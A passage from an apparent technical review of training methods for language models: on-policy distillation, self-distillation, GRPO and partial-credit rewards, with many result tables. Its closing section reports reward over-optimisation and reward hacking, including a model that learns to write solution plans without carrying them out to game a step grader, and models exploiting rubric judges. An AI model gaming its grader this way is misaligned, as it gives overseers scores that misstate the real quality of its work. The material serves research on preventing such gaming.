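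| 1.7B base, 4B GRPO (five passes) | 1.0% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| 4B base, 4B GRPO (one pass) | 6.1% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 12.4% | 10.1% | 12.6% |
| 4B base, 4B GRPO (five passes) | 6.1% | 16.1% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| 1.7B, 4B Instruct | 8.7% | 26.1% | 15.1% | 28.6% | 24.4% | 28.3% |
| 1.7B, 30B Instruct | 8.7% | 27.5% | 15.6% | 29.0% | 26.8% | 28.9% |
| 4B, 30B Instruct | 19.2% | 47.6% | 32.9% | 44.9% | 48.2% | 51.4% |
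| 8B, 30B Instruct | 19.3% | 49.6% | 37.1% | 49.6% | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| 8B, 4B Instruct | 19.3% | 47.5% | 29.9% | 48.1% | 42.8% | 49.3% |

Grading one random token, typically out of one or two thousand, improved every student. It produced between 37% and 94% of the gain from grading all tokens, with a median of about half. Grading a random 0.1% of tokens, or three to four per attempt, raised the median to 89%. Grading more tokens therefore helped, but the typical student got most of the gain from a thousandth of them.

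On average, the update from a random token points in the same direction as the update from all tokens, but it is much noisier. Training uses thousands of attempts, so much of the noise cancels. The optimiser also rescales its updates, so even a few tokens can move the parameters a useful distance.

Using only the two tokens with the highest and lowest grades worked better than using all tokens in six pairs, equally well in one and worse in two. Many of these differences are small. Each average comes from eight attempts at each of 90 problems, so its sampling error can be nearly 2 percentage points. Liu and colleagues conclude that in every pair at least one sparse method matched or beat full grading, but this compares the best of several methods with a single baseline. In the second row of the table, none of their six main sparse methods scored above 5.8%, compared with 7.5% for full grading.

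They also varied how extreme a grade had to be before the update used it. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter student with the 30-billion-parameter teacher:

| Tokens used | Share of all tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 47.6% |
| Grade below −2 | 3.1% | 45.1% |
| Grade below −4 | 0.98% | 46.7% |
| Grade below −8 | 0.17% | 48.1% |
| Grade below −16 | 0.012% | 39.7% |
| Grade below −32 | Under 0.0001% | 21.4% |
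| Grade above 1 | 2.0% | 39.3% |
| Grade above 3.5 | 0.011% | 45.4% |

Among the low grades, accuracy fell slightly, recovered as the number of tokens shrank, and then collapsed. The initial drop is close to the sampling error. The high grades give clearer evidence that using more tokens can lower accuracy, since using 2% of them gave lower accuracy than using about one in 9,000.

### What the extreme tokens contribute

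The update uses only one token, but the teacher has to grade every token in an attempt to find the highest or lowest grade, so the results for extreme tokens don't show that a teacher could provide only one or two grades. The results for random tokens do show this, because the trainer can choose the position before the teacher grades anything. Both methods save memory, but neither saves much time, since the student still has to write the whole attempt.

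The highest-graded token in an attempt typically had a grade above 3, meaning the teacher gave it at least 20 times the probability that the student did. The lowest typically had a grade below −16, meaning the teacher's probability was about nine million times lower than the student's. Liu and colleagues inspected the selected tokens from the first 20 steps of one run and found that most of the lowest-graded ones were correct but not what the teacher would have written. Only a few were real errors, such as giving the least common multiple of 15 and 16 as 272 when it is 240. The highest-graded tokens included digits, mathematical terms, and words such as "Wait" and "But" that change the direction of the reasoning.

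Training on the highest-graded tokens also made some students less like their teachers. With the 8-billion-parameter student and the 4-billion-parameter teacher, this training raised the reverse KL divergence from 0.27 to 1.12, while full grading lowered it to 0.18. The two methods had about the same accuracy, at 48.1% and 47.5%.

One possible reason is that a few tokens were enough to bring back the students' existing habit of writing long answers, since Liu and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with thinking mode switched off. That would require much less information than teaching a new skill. This student's answers averaged about 3,600 tokens before training, 9,100 after full grading and 16,300 after training on the highest-graded tokens. Training on those tokens also produced longer answers than full grading in all four other pairs with Instruct teachers.

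Checks on other tasks and models gave mixed support:

- On code, one random token again improved both students. The highest- and lowest-graded tokens together beat full grading when the models had many attempts at each problem.
- With an 8-billion-parameter Llama student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher, the lowest-graded token roughly matched full grading, as did a method that used the top and bottom 0.05% of grades. The other sparse methods, including random tokens, brought no improvement.
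- With Gemma and Mistral models, even full grading failed to help, so Liu and colleagues left them out of the comparison.

They also tried PPO, which estimates an advantage for each token from the outcome. In one version of the training software, PPO failed when it used all tokens, while several sparse variants worked. Ordinary PPO also worked in a newer version with the same settings, so the original failure is poor evidence against using every token. There, the sparse variants matched or beat ordinary PPO on one AIME set with many attempts per problem, but fell behind on another.

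In preliminary trials with GRPO, which gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, training on so few tokens did not improve the model. Training on a random token thus seems to help when a teacher graded that specific token, but not when the token only shares the grade of the whole attempt. If this holds up, it suggests that the content of the grades matters more than their number.

### Repetitive and harmful grades

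Most of the remaining grades may be redundant. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) saved 64 attempts at one mathematics problem and trained a student on their first 128 tokens, first 512 tokens, and so on up to 7,168. Training on more than the first 1,024 tokens hardly improved accuracy on other problems.

One experiment tested whether later tokens were less useful or just repetitive. It split the first 4,096 tokens into four equal blocks and trained the student on one block at a time. Each time, training closed about 92% of the gap between the student's and teacher's probabilities in that block, and 47% to 70% of the gap in the blocks without grades. Accuracy was between 52.6% and 56.5% for all four blocks. Later blocks therefore taught the student nearly as much as early ones, but much of what the blocks taught was the same.

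Other grades can do harm. In *DIAL-OPD*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 0.6 billion parameters. Grading a random 80% of tokens gave 38.4% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 30.2% for grading all of them. Dropping a random fifth of the grades seems unlikely to raise accuracy by 8 points. Every random share from 40% to 90% beat full grading, but all were compared with the same full-grading run, so an unluckily low score on that run would produce this pattern. With a larger student, grading a random 30% of tokens beat full grading by only 1.4 points.

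Their test of which tokens to grade is more convincing. Selecting the 10% of tokens with the largest grades, positive or negative, gave 25.6% accuracy. But a grade depends only on the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a token, so a token gets the same grade if the teacher raises its probability from 0.08 to 0.8 or from 0.0001 to 0.001, although in the second case neither model would normally write it. Tokens to which both models gave at most 1% made up about a fifth of the selection but half of its total grade. Replacing them with the tokens that had the next-largest grades raised accuracy to 38.4%, without grading any more tokens.

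Zhao and colleagues therefore select tokens by a score that also takes the size of the probabilities into account:

$$s = |\log q - \log p|^{\,1-\beta}\;|q - p|^{\,\beta}$$

where p is the student's probability, q is the teacher's, and β sets how much the absolute difference counts. With β at 0.5, the first token above scores 1.29 and the second only 0.05. Using 40% of tokens, this method beat full grading by up to 5.25 points on average over seven mathematics benchmarks.

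### Grading only the beginning

A trainer can save much more computation by stopping the student early, since the teacher can grade an unfinished attempt. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (February 2026). With Qwen3-8B-Base as the student, training on full graded attempts raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 5.2% to 44.2%. Stopping each attempt after 2,048 tokens raised it to 39.2% with less than a tenth of the computation. Starting with very short attempts and lengthening them by 256 tokens at each step raised it to 44.0% with less than half the computation of full attempts.

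Another comparison used stretches of 1,024 tokens from different parts of the attempts. After 30 training steps, the first stretch gave 34.8%, the next two about 16%, a fourth 22.5% and the last 1,024 tokens 23.8%. The number of grades was the same for each stretch, so position alone made a difference of up to 19 points.

Yao and colleagues found much smaller differences between positions, probably because their student had already learned to reason at length, whereas Qwen3-8B-Base had not. A good opening can improve the rest of the answer. When Zhang and colleagues gave the untrained model the first 128 tokens of the teacher's solution to one AIME problem, it avoided an early algebra mistake and finished correctly. If training never improves the opening, later grades apply to text that follows a bad start, where the teacher may be less reliable.

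Stopping attempts after 1,024 tokens improved the smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, at mathematics, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 9.1% to 1.9%. Grading full attempts raised that accuracy to 41.3%, and gradually lengthening the attempts raised it to 39.4%. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) objects that cutting attempts short changes the training objective unless the trainer compensates for the missing tokens. Yao and colleagues accept some of this bias but limit it by drawing a random length for each batch, so that the student still trains on some long attempts. This gave slightly better mathematics results than full grading, with about 45% of the compute per update.

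### Do the grades point towards success?

None of these experiments directly measures whether a particular grade helps. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, a study from Apple, did so by having the student finish the same answer many times from different points. For each candidate token j, this gives an estimate of S_j, the student's chance of success after writing it. If P_j is the probability that the student writes that token, the ideal update changes the token's score in proportion to

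$$P_j\,(S_j - \bar S), \qquad \bar S = \sum_k P_k S_k$$

This update makes a token more likely if it leads to success more often than average. Distillation with reverse KL has the same form, but replaces S_j with the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Armandpour and colleagues scored the agreement between the two updates from −1 to +1. With only two candidate tokens, each update raises one and lowers the other, so the score is either +1 or −1.

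The average agreement was only about +0.03 for two small Qwen3 students on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and it varied enormously between tokens. If every score were +1 or −1, the grades would have pointed in the right direction about 51% of the time. Agreement was higher in failed attempts than in successful ones (for the larger student, 0.058 versus 0.001). Larger disagreements between student and teacher were slightly more likely to be helpful, but the correlation was below 0.05, so the size of a grade is a poor guide to its value for ordinary tokens.

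A weak average can still produce large gains over many attempts, and the measure misses some benefits. It measures whether a token helps the student at its current ability, so it doesn't count the benefit of starting a method the student hasn't mastered yet.

The best teacher depended on the student and the task. When the smallest student taught itself with a correct solution in its prompt, the teaching agreed with the ideal update two to three times as well as teaching from larger models did. For the other student, an 8-billion-parameter teacher was about as good as the best form of self-teaching on BoolQ. Adding a wrong solution to the prompt reduced agreement on short questions but gave the best results on the two hardest of the four AIME questions. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, and four questions are too few to establish a rule.

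Armandpour and colleagues also show that a version of GRPO follows the ideal update on average, so outcome rewards are noisy but move the model toward the right goal. A teacher's grades provide more signal but may move it toward a different goal. This qualifies the argument about bits, since a trainer can reduce noise with more attempts but can't correct a teacher's preferences by collecting more of its grades.

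The number of graded tokens explains only part of distillation's advantage. With Qwen3 students, grading three or four random tokens instead of one recovered most of the gain, and grading thousands more added little. Changing which tokens were graded, but not how many, sometimes changed accuracy by more than 10 points. The other factor is the teacher's knowledge, which every successful distillation run had. But the student can be slow to take it up because the update formula also includes P_j, so a token the student almost never writes barely gains probability in a single step, however strongly the teacher favours it.

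## Do the learned skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

A model often learns faster from token grades than from an outcome reward, but most of the evidence comes from tests that resemble the training problems. On other tests, the result depends partly on what counts as unfamiliar, because a model can improve on one kind of unfamiliar task and get worse on another. Researchers have used "unfamiliar" to mean harder problems in the same subject, problems from another subject, tasks that need two skills at once, and benchmarks that came out after training.

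### Self-distillation on new mathematics problems

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with SDPO, in which a model grades its own attempts after reading a hint. They trained models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and tested them on new ones from the AIME and the AMC, an easier American competition. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had earlier learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. GRPO raised its accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0% on the 2024 AIME and from 89.3% to 91.1% on the AMC. SDPO with full solutions as hints cut accuracy by about 40% of its starting value on the AIME and about 15% on the AMC.

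Other models also got worse on the AIME. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B lost 12% of its accuracy and Qwen3-1.7B lost 46%. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B fell from 25% to 23% on the AIME but rose from 67% to 73% on the AMC. GRPO raised both scores by much more.

### What a hint does to the teacher

Reasoning models often write "wait", "maybe" or "hmm" before they reconsider a step. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the student no longer expressing this doubt. A teacher with the solution in its prompt rarely needs to reconsider, so it gives these words a low probability. The student learns to leave them out, even though it won't have the solution during the test.

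If this is right, a more informative hint should do more damage. The information that a hint c provides about an ideal answer y* to a question x is

$$I(y^*; c \mid x) = H(y^* \mid x) - H(y^* \mid x, c)$$

where H measures uncertainty, so the formula gives the amount of uncertainty that the hint removes. Kim and colleagues had the DeepSeek model answer 100 problems that it could sometimes solve, with four levels of help. They counted ten words that express doubt, including "perhaps", "actually" and "check".

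| Hint | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Final write-up of a solution, without the reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer that the model wrote with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

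The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows that doubt words became rarer even relative to answer length. Mathematically, neither of the two middle hints can contain more information than the full solution. The accuracy figures suggest which of the two contains more, but the mathematics doesn't prove it.

The token grades are consistent with this explanation. The student's and teacher's predictions differed 6.8 times as much as average for "Hmm" at the start of a sentence, and about twice as much for "Wait". After training with SDPO, the student was less likely to express doubt and also spread its probability over fewer possible next tokens, whereas GRPO made the spread slightly wider.

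One AIME problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read downwards add up to 99. The digits in each column must therefore add up to 9, and the digits in the top row must add up to 8. The GRPO-trained model checked its work several times, applied both conditions and got the correct answer, 45. The SDPO-trained model counted ten possible pairs for each column and multiplied them to get 1,000, but did not apply the condition on the top row.

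### Whether the missing doubt causes the errors

Kim and colleagues first tested the explanation with ordinary imitation. They trained one copy of the DeepSeek model on 800 correct answers it had written without help, and another on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view. AIME accuracy fell from 54.8% to 51.0% for the first copy and to 20.2% for the second, so training on correct answers can greatly reduce accuracy. But the answers written with help were also about a sixth as long as the others, so their lack of doubt may not have been the only cause.

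Their second test removed the teacher altogether. They trained the model with GRPO but changed the advantage of each of the ten doubt words to

$$\tilde{A}_t = \min(A_t,\,-0.5)$$

In a group of four attempts with one success, the word "wait" in the successful attempt would normally get an advantage of +1.73. Here it gets −0.5, so the model learns to avoid the word even when the answer is right. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO.

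This is good evidence that suppressing such words can cause harm. It doesn't show that suppressing them explains the whole loss under SDPO, since length changed again. The penalty also covered "check", and a model that learns not to write "check" may do less checking. Kim and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller because their list missed other expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure".

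Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty raised the average number of doubt words in its own answers from 8.8 to 31.4, but the student still lost much of its accuracy. Perhaps a teacher that knows the solution can add these words without putting them where a model working alone would need to stop and reconsider.

### Why chemistry looked different

In the original experiments by Hübotter and colleagues, SDPO had its largest lead over GRPO in chemistry, where its answers also became much shorter. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights. Hübotter and colleagues trained on 90% of the questions and tested on the other 10%, so the test questions differed from the training questions mostly in their details. A model that has practised the same procedure hundreds of times has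 less to reconsider, so it can give shorter answers.

Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On new problems, SDPO reduced accuracy most when the training set was smallest, and even with the full set the model remained below its starting accuracy.

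The same thing happens in chemistry when the test covers other subjects. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one domain at a time and tested it on all five. The table shows its accuracy in the training domain and the average change in the other four in percentage points.

| Training domain | Before | SDPO | GRPO | SDPO, other domains | GRPO, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5% | 52.5% | 51.0% | −12.8 | +1.2 |
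| Chemistry | 41.3% | 77.7% | 68.9% | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 59.0% | 73.5% | 76.2% | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2% | 73.1% | 72.4% | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 57.9% | 53.5% | 66.3% | +0.9 | −2.1 |

Training on chemistry gave SDPO its best result and its largest loss in other domains. Training on tool use was the exception, where SDPO slightly improved performance in the other domains and GRPO slightly reduced it. Some losses varied a lot between runs. After SDPO training on chemistry, for example, accuracy on tool use averaged 30.6%, with a standard deviation of almost 20 points over four runs.

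### Changing the hint or the teacher

When Kim and colleagues made the hint less informative by removing the reasoning from the solutions and leaving only the final write-up, the DeepSeek model lost less accuracy but still did worse than before training. Full solutions are not always harmful, though. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes two settings that improved with them and one that got worse.

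Several proposed remedies try to keep what is useful in a hint and discard the rest:

- *MASS* (2026) hides different parts of the solution from the teacher and combines the resulting grades, which may make the student less specialised.
- *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, describes a method that estimates how much of a grade comes from seeing the answer and subtracts it. The student's use of doubt words then stays stable.
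- Another method in the review replaces the solution with criteria for a good answer. This preserves a variety of approaches, but the gains in accuracy are very modest.
- *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) found that limiting the teacher's influence on individual tokens recovered little of the lost accuracy. Its own method also limits how far the student drifts over time.

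A teacher that reasons at greater length than the student can improve the student's accuracy on new problems. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), Adhinarta and colleagues call this kind of transfer "reasoning arbitrage". They trained Qwen3-8B using OPSD, with the teacher in thinking mode and the student answering directly. Accuracy on three new sets of competition problems rose from 19.3% to 33.1% when the teacher saw the correct solution, 33.2% when it saw the solution to a different problem, and 44.6% when it saw no solution. GRPO reached 23.7%.

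Token grades therefore beat an outcome reward on new problems here, but the gain is less impressive given that the untrained model scored 63.1% on the same problems with thinking mode on. Kim and colleagues also found that a similar arrangement improved Qwen3-1.7B at first, but accuracy declined as training continued.

### Students of outcome-trained teachers

A student can also learn less from a teacher without a hint than familiar tests suggest. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3-8B with GRPO, each on a different set of mathematics problems. Each copy then acted as a teacher, grading the tokens of a student that started from the original Qwen3-8B. On familiar tests, the students reached 97.1% of their teachers' scores. On harder tests, the students averaged 8.56 percentage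 points below the original model, and the teachers 11.43 points below.

The students thus kept more of the original model's ability than the teachers did. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that this is because distillation changed the students' parameters only about 55% as much as GRPO changed the teachers'.

The size of the teachers' loss depends on an unusual definition of familiar tests. Wang and colleagues counted a test as familiar if all three teachers kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it. Two tests met this condition, and the AMC and two AIME sets did not. By this definition, at least one teacher lost accuracy on every "unfamiliar" test, so the 11.43-point loss is weak evidence that GRPO generally harms distant skills. The training also limited answers to 8,192 or 16,384 tokens, while the AIME tests allowed 32,768, so some teachers may have learned to stop too soon.

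A smaller experiment avoids this circularity. Wang and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They trained a teacher with GRPO on problems with 11 to 14 operations, distilled it into a student on similar problems, and tested both on problems with 15 to 17. They measured how much of the teacher's improvement the student acquired:

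$$\frac{s_{\text{student}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{teacher}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

where each s is an accuracy. If the base model scores 20%, the teacher 60% and the student 52%, the ratio is 0.8. The students acquired 93% to 96% of the improvement on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but only 76% to 86% on the longer ones. Both kinds of training improved the model beyond the range it had practised, and the outcome reward improved it more.

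### Better teachers and broader data

To test whether students do worse on hard problems only because their teachers do, Wang and colleagues replaced the GRPO-trained teachers with Qwen3-32B, which was better than the student on most tests, including the AIME. The students reached 99.3% of the new teacher's score on familiar tests. On unfamiliar tests, they lost less than with the GRPO-trained teachers but still fell 2.96 points below the original Qwen3-8B. The teacher grades only what the student writes on the training problems, so if these are all easy, the student gets no direct guidance on harder ones.

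Wang and colleagues then kept the strong teacher but drew 10% of the training problems from a more varied collection, with the rest still school word problems. The student now outperformed the original model on all five tests and matched the teacher's pass@8 scores of 86.7% and 83.3% on the two AIME sets. Pass@8 measures the chance of solving a problem in at least one of eight attempts, whereas the earlier losses were in average accuracy, so the AIME results alone don't show that average accuracy recovered too.

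Without better teachers, training on broader data did not keep scores on the unfamiliar tests from falling below the original model's. Students that learned from two or three GRPO-trained teachers, each grading problems from its own dataset, averaged 11.18 points below the original model. Models trained with GRPO on the same mixtures of datasets averaged 15.73 points below it.

Another remedy uses the original model as an additional teacher. Wang and colleagues added coding problems to the training set and had the original Qwen3-8B grade the student's attempts at them. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, slightly above the original model's score, while accuracy on school word problems fell by 0.2 points. Five of the eight scores on unfamiliar tasks improved. Coding problems helped with mathematics here, so the extra data does not have to resemble the test.

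### Tasks that combine skills

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model can use two skills together after learning them separately. In one experiment, a coding teacher and a long-document teacher each graded a student model in its own speciality. The student improved from 92.7% to 96.3% on a coding test and from 40.5% to 53.7% on long documents. But its score on questions about long pieces of code stayed at 44%, while the teachers scored 50% and 58%. A model trained with GRPO on both kinds of task scored 46%. The scores on this last test are all multiples of two, which suggests it had 50 questions, so the student and the GRPO model may differ by a single answer.

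Other combinations worked a little better. After training on coding and tool use, the student solved 8.1% of software repair tasks, up from 6.6%. The GRPO model solved 7.8%, and the teacher 9.8%. After training on mathematics and long documents, the student improved on one combined test and got slightly worse on another. Across the three experiments, the distilled students averaged 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks, and the GRPO models 26% below. The teachers came from outside the experiment, and some had many more parameters, so part of this gap comes from abilities they already had.

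The outcome reward had a clear advantage in a much smaller model. Wang and colleagues taught a three-layer network two arithmetic operations separately, then asked it to apply one after the other. After a short period of imitation, reinforcement learning with the outcome reward reached 93% and 90% accuracy for the two possible orders. Distillation reached 78% and 74%, even though the teachers could solve almost none of the combined problems. The outcome reward may have worked better on this task, which the network could fully learn, because it did not depend on the teachers' imperfect knowledge.

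### Partial credit for coding agents

The most encouraging results on new benchmarks come from an outcome reward with partial credit. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks from the data company Surge AI, where they work. In most of the tasks, the model had to change an existing program without breaking it. The reward was

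$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{all existing behaviour still works}] \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j$$

where F_j is the score on the j-th check of the requested change. An attempt that meets 3 of 12 checks gets 0.25, while one that meets all 12 but breaks an existing feature gets 0. For tasks with no existing behaviour to protect, the reward was just the share of checks passed. As with other partial-credit rewards, the trainer can often still compare attempts in a group where none fully succeeded.

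The model improved on all six benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried.

| Benchmark | Difference from training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Same general format | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Larger changes to programs | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Different agent software | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, with internet access | 1.4% | 12.1% |
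| Terminal-Bench 4 | A revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Projects lasting hours, different agent software | 5.0% | 25.0% |

DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, and SWE-Marathon came out after Surge AI had collected the training tasks, so nobody could have chosen the tasks to fit these benchmarks. Some of the numbers are small, though, such as the gain on SWE-Marathon from one project in 20 to five, and most scores come from a single run. The combined gain on the later benchmarks is still statistically significant (p = 0.004) when the two related Terminal-Bench versions are counted as one.

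Mehta and colleagues argue that the model learned to finish its work more carefully. Before training, its failed attempts on DeepSWE passed a median of 86% of the tests for the requested change. It often built most of a feature and missed one requirement. After training, one task required it to write a file decompressor with no existing tool to check the results. It first wrote a compressor, which let it create test files and confirm that the decompressor recovered them. None of the training tasks involved compression.

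These examples come from tasks that only the trained model solved, so they may overstate how consistently its habits changed. The median number of steps on DeepSWE fell from 150 to 98, which suggests that a model can do less work overall and still check it better. But Mehta and colleagues did not train a comparison model with right-or-wrong rewards or token grades, so the improvement may have come more from the carefully written tasks than from partial credit.

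### What GRPO needs from pretraining

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, argue that GRPO works only if earlier training has already given the model some ability at the task. Their theory assumes a right-or-wrong reward and a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the base model solves a problem with probability Q, the ideal trained model solves it with probability

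$$\frac{Qa}{1 - Q + Qa}, \qquad a = e^{1/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. If a is 100, a success rate of 1% rises to about 50%, a rate of 0.01% rises to about 1%, and a rate of zero stays at zero.

The formula treats each problem separately. In a real network, training on one problem also changes the answers to others, so the formula can't predict which skills will transfer. It also puts no limit on methods that omit the penalty, such as the one Mehta and colleagues used.

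Ni and colleagues trained 45-million-parameter models from scratch to manipulate short strings such as TSKE3. One operation replaces each character according to a fixed rule, and another moves the first character to the end. Models trained on one or two replacements in a row scored 0% on three, even after GRPO training on three-step problems. When three-step problems made up between 2.5% and 33.3% of pretraining, accuracy on them rose by 8 to 39 percentage points. GRPO on two-step problems then also improved three-step accuracy, but GRPO on one-step problems did not.

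Combining the two operations gave a similar result. Models that had only seen them separately scored 0% on the combination, before and after GRPO. When 2.5% of the pretraining examples combined them, the models scored 75%, and GRPO could raise that by up to 10 points.

In one partial exception, models pretrained only on two and three replacements scored 0% on a single replacement, but GRPO training on single replacements raised their score by about 6 points. A single replacement is part of the longer tasks, so the models probably already had a chance of success that was too small to show up in the test.

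These experiments test unfamiliar tasks more strictly than the others, because the researchers controlled all the data the models were trained on. However, they used only 1,000 examples for GRPO, and a larger budget can bring out a skill that a short run misses, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found with their puzzle games. The results therefore show how much pretraining matters, but they do not establish a fixed limit on what GRPO can learn.

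### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once we state what each model is compared with. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, distillation looks successful when the distilled model is compared with its teacher on familiar tests, but harmful when it is compared with the original model on hard tests. Distillation also looks better than GRPO when both have lost accuracy. The GRPO models in the experiments by Kim and colleagues mostly kept or improved their accuracy, perhaps because they started with different abilities and trained on a wider range of problems than some of Wang's teachers.

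Whether skills carry over also depends on the teacher's advantage over the student. A teacher with access to the solution can encourage shortcuts that fail when the solution is unavailable, while a teacher in thinking mode can encourage longer and more careful reasoning. A larger teacher can teach skills the student lacks, but the student needs varied problems to use them on. DRM's scores for reasoning quality, which came mostly from a much larger judge, also helped on unfamiliar tasks.

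Outcome rewards avoid the problem of a teacher relying on a hint that is missing at test time, but they don't guarantee transfer. In the bouncing-ball tests by Sun and colleagues, skills hardly carried over to problems that required a new insight. The coding benchmarks used by Mehta and colleagues were new, but they required programming, testing and following instructions, which the model could already do. The model's gains are strong evidence that better working habits can transfer, but little evidence about whether the same reward would teach a kind of reasoning the model had never learned.

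## Can the grader be trusted on unfamiliar attempts?

Reward models, step graders and teachers are also language models, each trained on a particular set of examples. They can be accurate on attempts that resemble those examples but wrong about others. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more common, including those that score highly only because the grader misjudged them. A grader that was accurate before training may therefore become less accurate as the model changes.

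### Reward models and over-optimisation

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two of them have a probability of 49% each, with true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a quality of 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. Training changes the probability of each answer z to

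$$\pi_\lambda(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\lambda}$$

where π₀ is the probability before training, r is the reward, and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Suppose the spurious score is 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the other two. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, with these results:

| Training | Probability of the rare answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
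|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Mild (λ = 0.1) | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Strong (λ = 0.02) | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Among the base model's usual answers, the reward model scores the better ones higher, so it would look sound in a test on a small sample. Mild training improves quality by making those better answers more likely. As training gets stronger, the model shifts towards a rare bad answer that the reward model scores even higher, so the reward keeps rising while quality falls.

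Researchers call this pattern over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues studied it in 2023 with reward models that predicted human preferences, using a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that they found the gap between the two models' scores grew predictably with the amount of optimisation. It also reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but helps less with each round.

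Newer graders often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that over-optimisation occurs here too and does the most damage on unfamiliar tasks. A model trained on medical questions improved on a different medical benchmark until about step 240, when its gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined and was below its peak at step 600, while the rubric score used as a proxy rose to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

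*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model can't keep optimising the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training. It cites work in which models learned to exploit the judge's biases, or to satisfy the literal wording of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers fell.

A reward can also be inaccurate without causing this problem. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount on every answer still ranks the answers correctly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward's accuracy matters most among the best answers. That accuracy is particularly hard to achieve on unsolved tasks, because the base model's attempts include no correct answers for a reward model to learn from.

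The same divergence can occur when a reward measures how a model works. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a behavioural reward was about 0.50 after 1,000 steps, while accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training later collapsed. The developers suspected that the length limit was cutting answers off, but training collapsed again after they doubled the limit.

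### How models game step graders

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) documented the kind of gaming that DeepSeek had feared. The researchers used a step grader trained on OpenAI's human labels. They first credited each reasoning step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, as is usual in reinforcement learning. Training collapsed after 25 training steps. By training step 80, the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%.

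The model had learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. Suppose a solution has two planning steps followed by a wrong calculation and a wrong answer:

| Step | Grader's score | Sum of this and later scores | Worst-step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First planning step | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Second planning step | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Wrong answer | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

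With summed credit, planning becomes more likely and calculating less likely, so the model can raise its score by stopping after the plan. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the score of the worst step:

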